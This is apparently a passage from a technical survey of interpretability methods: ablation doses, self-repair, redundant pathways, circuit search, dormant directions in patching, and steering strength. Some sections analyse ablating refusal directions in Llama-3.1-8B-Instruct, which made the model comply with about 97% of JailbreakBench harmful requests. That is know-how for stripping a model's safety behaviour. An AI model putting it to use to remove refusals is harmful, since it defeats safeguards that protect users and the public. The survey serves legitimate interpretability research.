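Most of these experiments compared only the intact component with the ablated one, which can't show whether a later component switches on when something is missing or responds gradually to how much is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: later components already respond to the signal before the ablation, mostly by opposing it, and ablation removes that opposition.

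Their scale requires a pair of prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as a true and a false version of the same statement. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on the prompt under study and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ is then a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

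If the activations are 6 and 2, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Possible replacements for the 6 give these doses:

| Replacement value $v$ | Dose $\lambda$ | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (original value) | 1 | No change |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | Removes the difference between the two prompts |
| 2 (partner's value) | −1 | Reverses the signal fully |
| 0 | −2 | Goes beyond full reversal |

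If the average activation over all prompts is also 4, replacing the 6 with the mean is a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −2. On this scale, a researcher who sets the activation to zero to remove the signal instead creates a signal for the opposite answer at twice the natural strength.

Mean replacement isn't always neutral either. Suppose another pair has activations of 6 and 5, so its midpoint is 5.5 and its contrast is −1. Replacing the 6 with the overall mean of 4 then gives a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude under mean replacement, all caused by pairs with small contrasts. Using the value from a random prompt is even less predictable. A prompt of the same type gives a dose near 1, which changes little, while a prompt of the opposite type gives a dose near −1.

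Differences in dose could explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda reported. This is a conjecture, because they used replacement text unrelated to the original and had no matched pairs from which to calculate a dose.

### Opposition before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in one fact. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the *verdict margin*, which is the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of words for the incorrect one.

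In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They then selected other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie", using only the model's weights. A direction here is either the fixed vector that a neuron or part of an attention head writes to the residual stream, or a vector obtained from a standard decomposition of a layer's weights.

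The experiment first set the core to a chosen dose. Then, in this altered model, it replaced a later direction's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt under the same kind of alteration. The resulting loss of verdict margin is the direction's contribution, $E$, which is positive when the direction supports the correct verdict and negative when it opposes it. Unlike the earlier studies, this experiment measures a total effect, which includes what the direction does through later layers.

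Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

This is the *affine law*. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly direction $r$ responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a *counterweight* if its slope is negative and a *relay* if its slope is positive, meaning that it passes the core's signal on.

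A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral shows how a counterweight produces apparent repair. Its fitted values are $\text{own} = -0.39$ and $\gamma = -0.40$, so it contributes about $-0.79$ to the verdict margin in the unaltered model, $-0.39$ at a dose of 0, and about zero at full reversal. Altering the core makes this neuron less harmful to the correct verdict by up to 0.79, but the neuron never does much to support that verdict in this range.

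Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following the law, but their criterion tests only whether there is a slope, not whether the response is straight. The simplest fit, which uses one intercept for both true and false statements, explained as little as 7% of the variation for one of the 68. A fit with separate intercepts did much better, explaining a median of between 82% and 91% of the variation in each of the four models.

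They also fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in these measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence that most of the directions don't switch abruptly. It isn't good evidence for a straight line in particular, because interpolating between neighboring doses and fitting a quadratic curve both predicted the new points better. The responses leveled off beyond full reversal, so the law doesn't cover many ordinary ablations that set an activation to zero.

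Later directions tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the connection is a lasting part of the model. This correlation doesn't favor counterweights over backups, however, because a backup component that responds to a missing signal would also need weights that read that signal.

### Does the law rule out backups?

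A component with a negative slope need not oppose the answer in the unaltered model, though the word "counterweight" suggests that it does. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has $\text{own} = 0.095$ and $\gamma = -0.093$. Its fitted contribution is almost zero (0.002) in the unaltered model, and it contributes 0.095 to the correct verdict when the core's signal is gone. It behaves as one would expect of a backup, except that it takes over gradually. The affine law describes how a component's contribution changes with the dose, and the component opposes the answer in the unaltered model only if $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$ is negative.

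Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with 300 pairs of name sentences. They treated two name movers in layer 9 as the core and measured the ten later heads in the known circuit. Seven of these heads followed the law, all with negative slopes, including five of the backup name movers. The researchers take this as evidence that the reported backup is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model."

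The copy-suppression head in layer 10 has a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next, a backup head's −0.13. Reduced opposition to the answer is a convincing explanation for the copy-suppression head, and it agrees with what McDougall and colleagues had found by other means. One of the seven heads is an ordinary name mover, which normally promotes the correct name, so a head with a negative slope can still support the answer.

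The two studies' accounts of the backup heads overlap more than their descriptions suggest. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name the more the name movers copy it, which implies a connection with a negative slope that is already active in the intact model. The accounts differ on whether to call the result a release of opposition. The backup heads' small direct effects before the removal suggest that it often isn't, but direct effects would miss any opposition that acts through later layers.

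Ahmad and colleagues also checked the effect of LayerNorm rescaling and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change for three prominent neurons. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between prompts instead of deleting them. A swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and they say their check doesn't apply to deletion.

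Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from a recent preprint with one main task and one answer position, and the proportion of counterweights partly reflects how they chose the directions. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that ignores the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They have good evidence that much of what looks like self-repair is a graded response already present in the model, but not that all self-repair works this way.

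### Interpreting a small effect

Suppose ablating component A lowers a logit from 5.0 to 4.2, although A's direct effect is 2.0. A later component, B, accounts for the difference. The same result could come from a backup or from a counterweight:

| | A | B | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablating A | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Backup, after | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Counterweight, before ablating A | 2.0 | −1.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
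| Counterweight, after | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If B is a backup, it supplies a replacement only because A is gone. The small total effect of removing A then understates A's role in normal operation, where A supplied 2.0 of the 5.0. The ablation still correctly shows that the behavior can mostly continue without A.

If B is a counterweight, A's direct effect overstates how much A matters. B cancels 1.2 of A's contribution every time the model runs, so A never raised the logit by more than 0.8 overall. No other component takes over A's role after the ablation, and the small ablation effect accurately measures how much A normally matters.

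To tell whether B is a backup or a counterweight, a researcher can remove B's contribution while leaving A intact. The logit stays at 5.0 if B is a backup and rises to 6.2 if it is a counterweight. Partial ablation of A is less informative on its own, because a backup can also respond gradually, as the layer-24 neuron in Mistral does. Rescaling is a third possibility, which Rushing and Nanda suggest ruling out by freezing the normalization factor at its original value.

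Because repair is incomplete, the problem is less serious for some purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides part of their effect. The risk of misjudging a component is greater when it is borderline, or when repair hides much more of one component's effect than another's. Similarly, a direction that would have easily passed a necessity test with a fixed threshold may fail if repair hides 70% of its effect.

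### From heads to directions

The usual measure of self-repair works poorly for most concept directions. It compares an ablation's total effect with its direct effect, but a direction in an early or middle layer may have almost no direct effect on the output. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects and tiny direct ones. A harmfulness direction probably works similarly, by changing what later layers compute. The measure would then give a large negative number even if later layers had compensated for most of the damage. Measuring how each later component's contribution changes, as Ahmad and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires matched prompts.

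Compensation may also depend on information outside the removed direction. McDougall and colleagues tested this with the direction that GPT-2 uses to raise the logit of the correct name. When they removed this direction from the change in the name movers' output that reached later heads, most of the backup heads behaved almost as before. The signal that controlled whether the backup heads copied the name therefore lay mainly in directions perpendicular to this direction.

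Ablating the concept direction $v$ at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, removes anything that later layers write back along $v$, but those layers can still compensate along other directions. If a behavior survives ablation at one layer but disappears when $v$ is ablated at every layer, it might depend on components that restore $v$. However, ablating at every layer is also more likely to disrupt unrelated computations.

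Elazar and colleagues found that after they removed part-of-speech information from an earlier layer of BERT, probes could read it again in later layers. This shows that a model can recover removed information, but it is only indirect evidence of self-repair because they did not measure whether later components changed in a way that restored the output.

The directions that Ahmad and colleagues studied are closer to concept directions than whole heads are, but each comes from a single part of the model, while a concept direction computed as a difference in means usually combines the outputs of many components. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose affected later directions by more than the sum of changing each alone, because when only one was changed, the other still carried some of the signal. Ablating a concept direction removes the contributions of many components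 along it at once, so it may trigger more compensation than single-neuron tests would suggest.

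## How can redundant pathways be found when single ablations do nothing?

Removing two components together can expose redundancy that removing each one alone conceals. Suppose removing A lowers a behavior's score by 0.1, removing B also lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. If the two effects simply added, the joint loss would be 0.2. The remaining 0.6 is the interaction between A and B:

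$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B = 0.8 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.6$$

where $\delta$ is the loss from removing whatever the subscript names. Single ablations can't detect this 0.6 because they always leave A or B in place. The same number appears if the researcher removes A first and then tests B, since B's removal now costs 0.7 instead of 0.1.

### Redundancy or self-repair?

This kind of interaction shows that A and B can each compensate for the loss of the other. It doesn't show whether B was supplying its signal all along (redundancy) or changed its output when A was ablated (self-repair). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses "redundancy" more broadly, calling non-additive joint ablation "the signature of redundancy" and listing self-repair among the documented cases.

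Measuring B in the unmodified model helps to distinguish redundancy from self-repair. If B outputs almost nothing on prompts with the behavior, it can't be a redundant pathway, because a redundant pathway is already active before A is removed. If B is active, the researcher still has to remove A and measure B again. An output of 2 both times points to redundancy, while a rise from 0 to 2 points to self-repair.

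In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made these measurements on the name-moving heads of GPT-2 Small. The model's score for the correct name exceeded its score for the other name by 2.57. The researchers removed the three name-moving heads and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to this margin.

| | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
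| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. If the remaining heads had kept their original outputs, the margin would have fallen by about 2.5, so most of the margin that remained came from self-repair. The backup heads account for about half of the recovery. The rest came from heads outside the documented backup group, whose combined effect lowered the margin before the removal and raised it afterwards.

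Joint ablation also shows a large interaction here. Removing the name movers lowered performance by 0.28 and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.30, but removing both groups lowered it by 1.30. The effects were roughly additive for a random set of the same size, so the excess isn't just from removing eleven heads at once.

### When an excess is misleading

The measure can create an interaction. Suppose a refusal has log-odds of 6, and A and B each contribute 3. Their contributions add, so neither can replace the other. But removing either one alone lowers the probability of refusal from 99.8% to 95.3%, a loss of 4.5 percentage points, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The joint loss is 49.8 points, far more than the 9 points the two separate losses add up to. Gong and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a difference between raw scores.

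*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measured accuracy instead, in small transformers trained to sort. Across ten training runs, removing selected components individually lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The paper reports this as a 14-fold excess, but the 3.1 points appears to be an average per component, and the joint loss should be compared with the sum of the individual losses. With five components, for example, that sum would be 15.5 points and the ratio less than 3. The results from individual runs are more persuasive. In one run, removing a single component slightly raised accuracy on average, but removing the components together reduced it from 73% to zero.

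A large effect from several layers together isn't enough to show redundancy either. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked a model's attention from a marker to a name, one layer at a time. The largest effect on how often the model used the name as a shortcut was 41.2 percentage points, and no single layer matched the effect of blocking a window of four layers. The paper concludes that the model reads the name redundantly across the window, but four layers that each contribute a separate part would also produce this result. Redundancy would require the window's effect to exceed the sum of the four single-layer effects.

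### Why searches lose redundant parts

Automated circuit discovery looks for a small set of components, or connections between them, that accounts for a behavior. Its difficulty with redundancy has been known since *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which built a one-layer transformer whose two heads feed an OR function:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

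ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if either $x$ or $y$ is 1. None of the three search methods in the paper found both heads.

A search discards more redundant components if it restores each one before testing the next. Suppose a search uses the numbers at the start of this section and discards any component whose removal has an effect below 0.2. If it always tests against the intact model, it discards both A and B. A greedy search, which keeps its earlier removals in place, discards A because removing it has an effect of only 0.1, then keeps B because removing B now has an effect of 0.7. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. The resulting circuit appears to have one essential component, but the search order determines which one.

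Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, confirmed both outcomes in a similar toy model. They also found that circuits found in GPT-2 Small varied more between runs when the search only removed signals than when it also restored them.

Language models have too many combinations of components to find redundant pathways by testing them all. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets. Testing only pairs isn't enough, because if three components can each produce the behavior, removing any two still leaves one.

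Chen and colleagues instead ran the search in both directions, using the noising and denoising interventions described earlier. They classified a connection as part of an OR if restoring it had an effect but removing it did not, as part of an AND if the reverse was true, and as additive if both had an effect. This takes about twice as many tests as searching in one direction, rather than an exponential number. In the name task, connections classified as OR nearly always came from components with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name and feed the same later head.

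The classification depends on the threshold the researchers set for each intervention. If the removal search keeps many more connections than the restoration search, some additive connections are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about equal in size to limit this error, but this practical choice doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

### Searching again after the removal

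Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, starts from a set $S$ that the researcher already believes to be important. It removes each remaining component $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$, and ranks components by how much their effect grows:

$$\mathrm{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the list of changes in all the logits when $u$ is removed from the intact model, and $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the list when $u$ is removed after $S$. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the changes in a list, weighted by the model's original next-token probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor $\mathcal{E}$. In the example with A and B, the growth is large because removing B has a much larger effect once A is gone.

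Subtracting the intact effect matters because some components are important in both states. With the three name movers as $S$, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads and measured how well each ranking placed the eight known backups above the rest, using ROC-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them scored 0.603 in the intact model and 0.758 in the altered model. Ranking them by how much that effect grew between the two scored 0.941 and put six of the eight backups in the top 20. When they instead removed trios of other heads that did similar damage, the score for the same backups fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

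They also prove that information about each component in the intact model can be insufficient. In their example, the output depends on

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

where $q$ is 1 while $S$ is present and 0 afterwards, and the backup's activation $a$ is 1 throughout. While $q$ is 1, changing $a$ has no effect, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant component with an activation of 1. Once $q$ is 0, the output depends entirely on $a$. Gong and colleagues call this backup dormant, but for values of 0 and 1 the formula is simply OR, and the backup's activation never changes. By the definitions used here, it is a redundant pathway. The name-moving heads, by contrast, mostly show self-repair. Conditional co-ablation can find both and doesn't distinguish them.

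The proof still allows backups to be found in the intact model by comparing components with one another. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers scored 0.93 without any ablation. But removing the top-ranked heads together with the name movers reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less well than conditional co-ablation did.

The evidence for the method is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 Small, the average rank correlation between growth and how much repair each head carried was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method found groups of heads whose removal did more additional damage than removing random groups, but ranking heads by ordinary single ablation did better in three of the eight. The researcher must also identify $S$ before using the method.

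Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for animacy (whether something is alive) from four models, then searched the rest of each model for others. The best remaining circuits reproduced almost none of the behavior, which is evidence against a strong, compact backup. However, the search started from scores saved from the full model. If those scores also determined the new ranking, the search could have missed backups that matter only after the removal.

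### When later layers write the direction again

A concept direction can also be redundant with itself, because several layers may write to it. Suppose the component along $v$ is 4 after layer 10, and layers 11 and 12 normally add 1 each, for a total of 6. If they receive no signal along $v$, they add 2 each instead.

| Intervention | Component along $v$ after layer 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Ablate at layer 10 only | 4 |
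| Ablate at layer 10 and hold the later additions at 1 each | 2 |
| Ablate at layers 10, 11 and 12 | 0 |

If the behavior needs a component along $v$ above 3, it survives the ablation at layer 10 because of self-repair, and it stops when the researcher also holds the later additions at their normal values. If it needs only a component above 1, the normal additions are enough, and redundancy alone explains why it survives. Ablating $v$ at every layer stops the behavior in both cases. This tests whether the model needs any signal along $v$, but it doesn't show which layer supplies the signal or whether later layers changed what they add.

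*Freezing* a component means holding its output at the value it had in the intact model. This prevents the component from compensating for an ablation, but it also blocks any harm the ablation would cause through that component. If layer 11 normally reads $v$ and writes a refusal signal along another direction, freezing all of its output preserves that signal. Ablating $v$ at layer 10 then appears to have no effect, even if refusal depends on $v$. Freezing every later component would leave only the ablation's direct effect on the model's output. To test whether later layers rewrite $v$, a researcher should therefore freeze only what those layers write along $v$.

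Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads after removing the name movers, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the backup heads' response accounted for part of the repair. But freezing another set of eight, chosen by the change in each head's direct contribution, lowered the margin by 1.62. That set repeatedly included the copy-suppression head in layer 10, which lowers the correct name's score. Freezing this head keeps its suppression at full strength, so a loss after freezing can come from preventing the suppression from weakening (anti-erasure) as well as from blocking the backups.

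It is unknown whether refusal directions show the same kind of repair. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that when refusal partly recovers after an ablation, later components have stopped opposing refusal, but they have not tested this.

### Is layer 12 redundant for refusal?

A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied which direction to ablate at each of the model's 32 layers. The researcher computed a difference in means for every layer from 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts. Ablating each of these at its own layer alone identified layer 12 as the one with the strongest effect on refusal. The main comparison then used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench:

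| Ablation | Replies without a refusal keyword | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with no ablation at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The nearly equal scores in the last two rows show that also ablating at layer 12 makes little difference when the researcher is already ablating at the 31 other layers. But the ablation at layer 13 may remove the signal from layer 12 anyway, so the scores don't show that this signal is unnecessary.

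For example, suppose the activation after layer 12 has a component of 5 along that layer's direction, and the direction for layer 13 has a cosine of 0.96 with it. If nothing else changes, ablating the layer-13 direction reduces the component to $5 \times (1 - 0.96^2) \approx 0.39$. Only the computation between layer 12's output and the layer-13 ablation receives the full signal. Ablations before layer 12 may also have left little signal there. So ablating at layer 12 can be redundant even if the signal there is essential in the unmodified model.

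The replication's search for the strongest layer also complicates the conclusion. Ablating at layer 12 alone turned some refusals into compliance, so the other layers did not fully compensate on those prompts.

The experiment covers one model and scores refusal by keywords. The researcher found that the 3% of replies flagged as refusals under the first two methods were compliant, including one that said the importance of proper disposal "cannot be overstated". Because the compliance rates are so close to 100%, the refusal scores are more informative. Ablating layer 12's direction everywhere lowered these scores much further than ablating each layer's own direction, perhaps because the second method leaves some of the signal along layer 12's direction intact.

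A more direct test would remove only what layer 12 itself writes along the refusal direction, because ablating the residual stream at that layer also removes what earlier layers have written. The researcher could do the same for each other layer, first one at a time and then in groups, and measure refusal in log-odds. If the layers are redundant, removing their contributions together should lower the log-odds of refusal by more than the sum of the separate drops. Measuring how much each layer writes before and after the other contributions are removed would then show how much of that excess comes from self-repair.

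## Does inducing a behavior show that the model uses the direction?

Adding a direction can produce a behavior even if the model never uses that direction when it produces the behavior on its own. The intervention may activate a unit, a direction or a larger circuit that can change the output but stays inactive on ordinary prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a *hidden pathway*.

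### A direction with two unrelated parts

Patching along a direction changes the output only if the two prompts differ along it and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can combine two unrelated parts that each have only one of these properties. The part they call *causally disconnected* varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other part, which they call *dormant*, can affect the output but has about the same value on both prompts.

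For example, suppose an activation in some layer has two coordinates. The first is 4 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would produce a behavior if it rose above 1. On ordinary prompts with the concept, the model produces the behavior by a route that bypasses this layer. A researcher patches from a prompt with the concept, $(4,0)$, into a prompt without it, $(0,0)$. Patching along a direction gives the second activation the first one's component along it:

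| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The direction $(1,0)$ | $(4,0)$ | Absent |
| The direction $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | Absent |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(2,2)$ | Present |
| The whole activation | $(4,0)$ | Absent |

The two activations have components of about 2.83 and 0 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. This difference comes entirely from the disconnected coordinate, but the patch moves the activation equally along both coordinates. This raises the dormant coordinate to 2, which produces the behavior. Patching the whole activation has no effect because it sets the dormant coordinate to 0.

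Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from $(4,0)$ leaves $(2,-2)$. If a negative value in the dormant coordinate suppresses the behavior, this direction also passes the necessity test. Passing both tests therefore doesn't rule out a dormant pathway.

Activation addition doesn't need the disconnected part, because the researcher chooses the amount instead of taking it from another prompt. Adding 2 to the dormant coordinate is enough to induce the behavior. A difference in means is unlikely to induce the behavior through a dormant coordinate at natural strength, because such a coordinate has about the same average in both sets of prompts and nearly cancels in the subtraction. A direction optimized for its effect on the output, like the ones Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal, involves no such subtraction, so it can include a dormant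 coordinate.

### The experiments in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers copy one of the names based on this signal. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task.

To find a direction for this signal, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as if the concept had changed (here, as if the two names had switched places). They ran it separately on the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and on the residual stream after that layer, then tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and places. They measured the percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the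 other name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

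The MLP column resembles the two-coordinate example. Patching one direction removed nearly half the lead, but patching the whole activation slightly increased the lead. Most of the direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part. This layer converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation.

In the residual stream, patching the direction, the direction without its disconnected part, or the whole activation gave similar results. Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" more loosely there, as the part that has no direct effect on where the three main name movers attend. The direction that most changes where the name movers attend had a cosine of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. A bypass is less of a concern in the residual stream because any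 signal from earlier to later layers at that position has to pass through it.

In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they used DAS to change recalled facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along single directions in the MLP layers often worked, but it stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Changing the model's answer by intervening on a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

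### Dormant pathway or canceling signals?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their experiments reproduced the main contrast. Patching the learned direction produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream but only about 4% of the time in the MLP. They take the 4% to mean that the search found no relevant structure in the MLP, so they see no illusion to explain.

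They also object to measuring the lead in logits. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of its lead disappears, but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one signal. A component that reliably removes half of the lead matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone. The average lead in their experiment was also about 3.5 logits, far larger than in this example.

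Another objection is that the factual-recall experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and Wu and colleagues expect that it wouldn't work for other facts. This weakens the recall result, but the name experiment used held-out sentences.

Wu and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail too. They use an example from Makelov and colleagues, who illustrated dormant pathways with a small network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the input to the output. When the input is 1, replacing this coordinate with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the direction $(0,0,1)$ leaves $(0,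 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

This calculation depends on the vector's length. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, but $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5, because its connected part is the same once rescaled, so the check still can't distinguish the two directions. In GPT-2's MLP layer, up to 768 dimensions can affect the output, so this problem doesn't arise there.

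The two groups also disagree about what counts as part of a mechanism. In the two-coordinate example, $(4,0)$ is the sum of $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$. One can say that the concept varies along a disconnected coordinate while the other coordinate is dormant, or, equally accurately, that two directions carry the concept and their effects on the output cancel. Patching along only one of these directions exposes a signal that the other normally cancels. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about distributed representations, which interpretability methods ought to discover.

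Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the alternative description but consider it less likely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about names. They also argue that similar directions should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and almost exact cancellation in all of those layers would be surprising.

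Under both descriptions, the layer contributes almost nothing, on net, to the name-position signal on ordinary prompts, so the 46.7% effect is not evidence that the model relies on this layer for that signal. Choosing between the descriptions is harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers don't know which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so they have no correct answers for testing a method that distinguishes harmful departures from harmless ones.

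### Additions outside the natural range

An addition that is too strong can also activate a hidden pathway. Suppose a neuron responds only when the component along $v$ exceeds 15, and the component stays between 0 and 8 on ordinary prompts. Adding 20 along $v$ will activate the neuron, even though it plays no part in the model's behavior on those prompts.

The strength $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the natural range. A more informative unit is the average difference between prompts with and without the behavior. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average components along the unit vector $v$ in the two sets, the relative strength is

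$$k = \frac{\alpha}{m_+ - m_-}$$

Suppose the component averages 6 on prompts with the behavior and 2 on prompts without it. Then $\alpha = 4$ gives $k = 1$, which raises the average on prompts without the behavior from 2 to 6. With $\alpha = 20$, $k$ is 5 and the component reaches 22 on average. If the natural standard deviation is 1, this is 16 standard deviations above the average for prompts with the behavior. Adding the full difference-in-means vector $r$ always gives $k = 1$.

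Since prompts vary, researchers should also check the component's final value for each prompt. A component that starts at 5 reaches 9 when $k = 1$, which may already be unusual. The average difference may also be small compared with the variation within each set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that, across 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality, steering was more reliable when activations with and without the behavior were better separated along the difference in means.

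Another common scale is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses this ratio to compare steering strengths across layers and models. The ratio is useful for that, but it doesn't show whether the size of an addition is natural. If the residual stream in the example above has a length of 100, adding 20 gives a ratio of only 0.2, even though 20 is five times the natural difference.

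An activation can be unnatural even when its component along $v$ stays within its natural range. Suppose ordinary prompts give activations of either $(0,0)$ or $(4,4)$, and $v$ points along the first coordinate. Adding 4 to the first coordinate of $(0,0)$ gives $(4,0)$. Each coordinate's value occurs on ordinary prompts, but the combination does not. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ outputs 0 on both ordinary activations and 2 on this one, so it could produce a behavior that neither ordinary activation would. Adding the full difference in means, $(4,4)$, avoids this problem here because it changes both coordinates together.

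A behavior that appears only at $k = 5$ is therefore weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism. The large addition may have activated a hidden pathway, or it may have compensated for a missing partner signal, as in the earlier example where two signals had to exceed a threshold together. If the behavior appears at $k = 1$ and grows steadily as $k$ increases, it is less likely to be an artifact of excessive strength.

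### Different vectors with similar effects

A successful addition also doesn't identify a unique direction, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's null-space argument implies. In the two-coordinate example, adding $(0,2)$ or $(5,2)$ produces the same behavior because no later layer reads the first coordinate.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this by adding random vectors perpendicular to each steering vector. Classifiers scored the models' text for traits such as politeness. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, which they considered negligible.

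The models' logits changed much more. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits by a further 54% to 105% of the change from steering itself. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. The perpendicular vectors therefore affected the output, even though the trait classifiers mostly didn't detect it.

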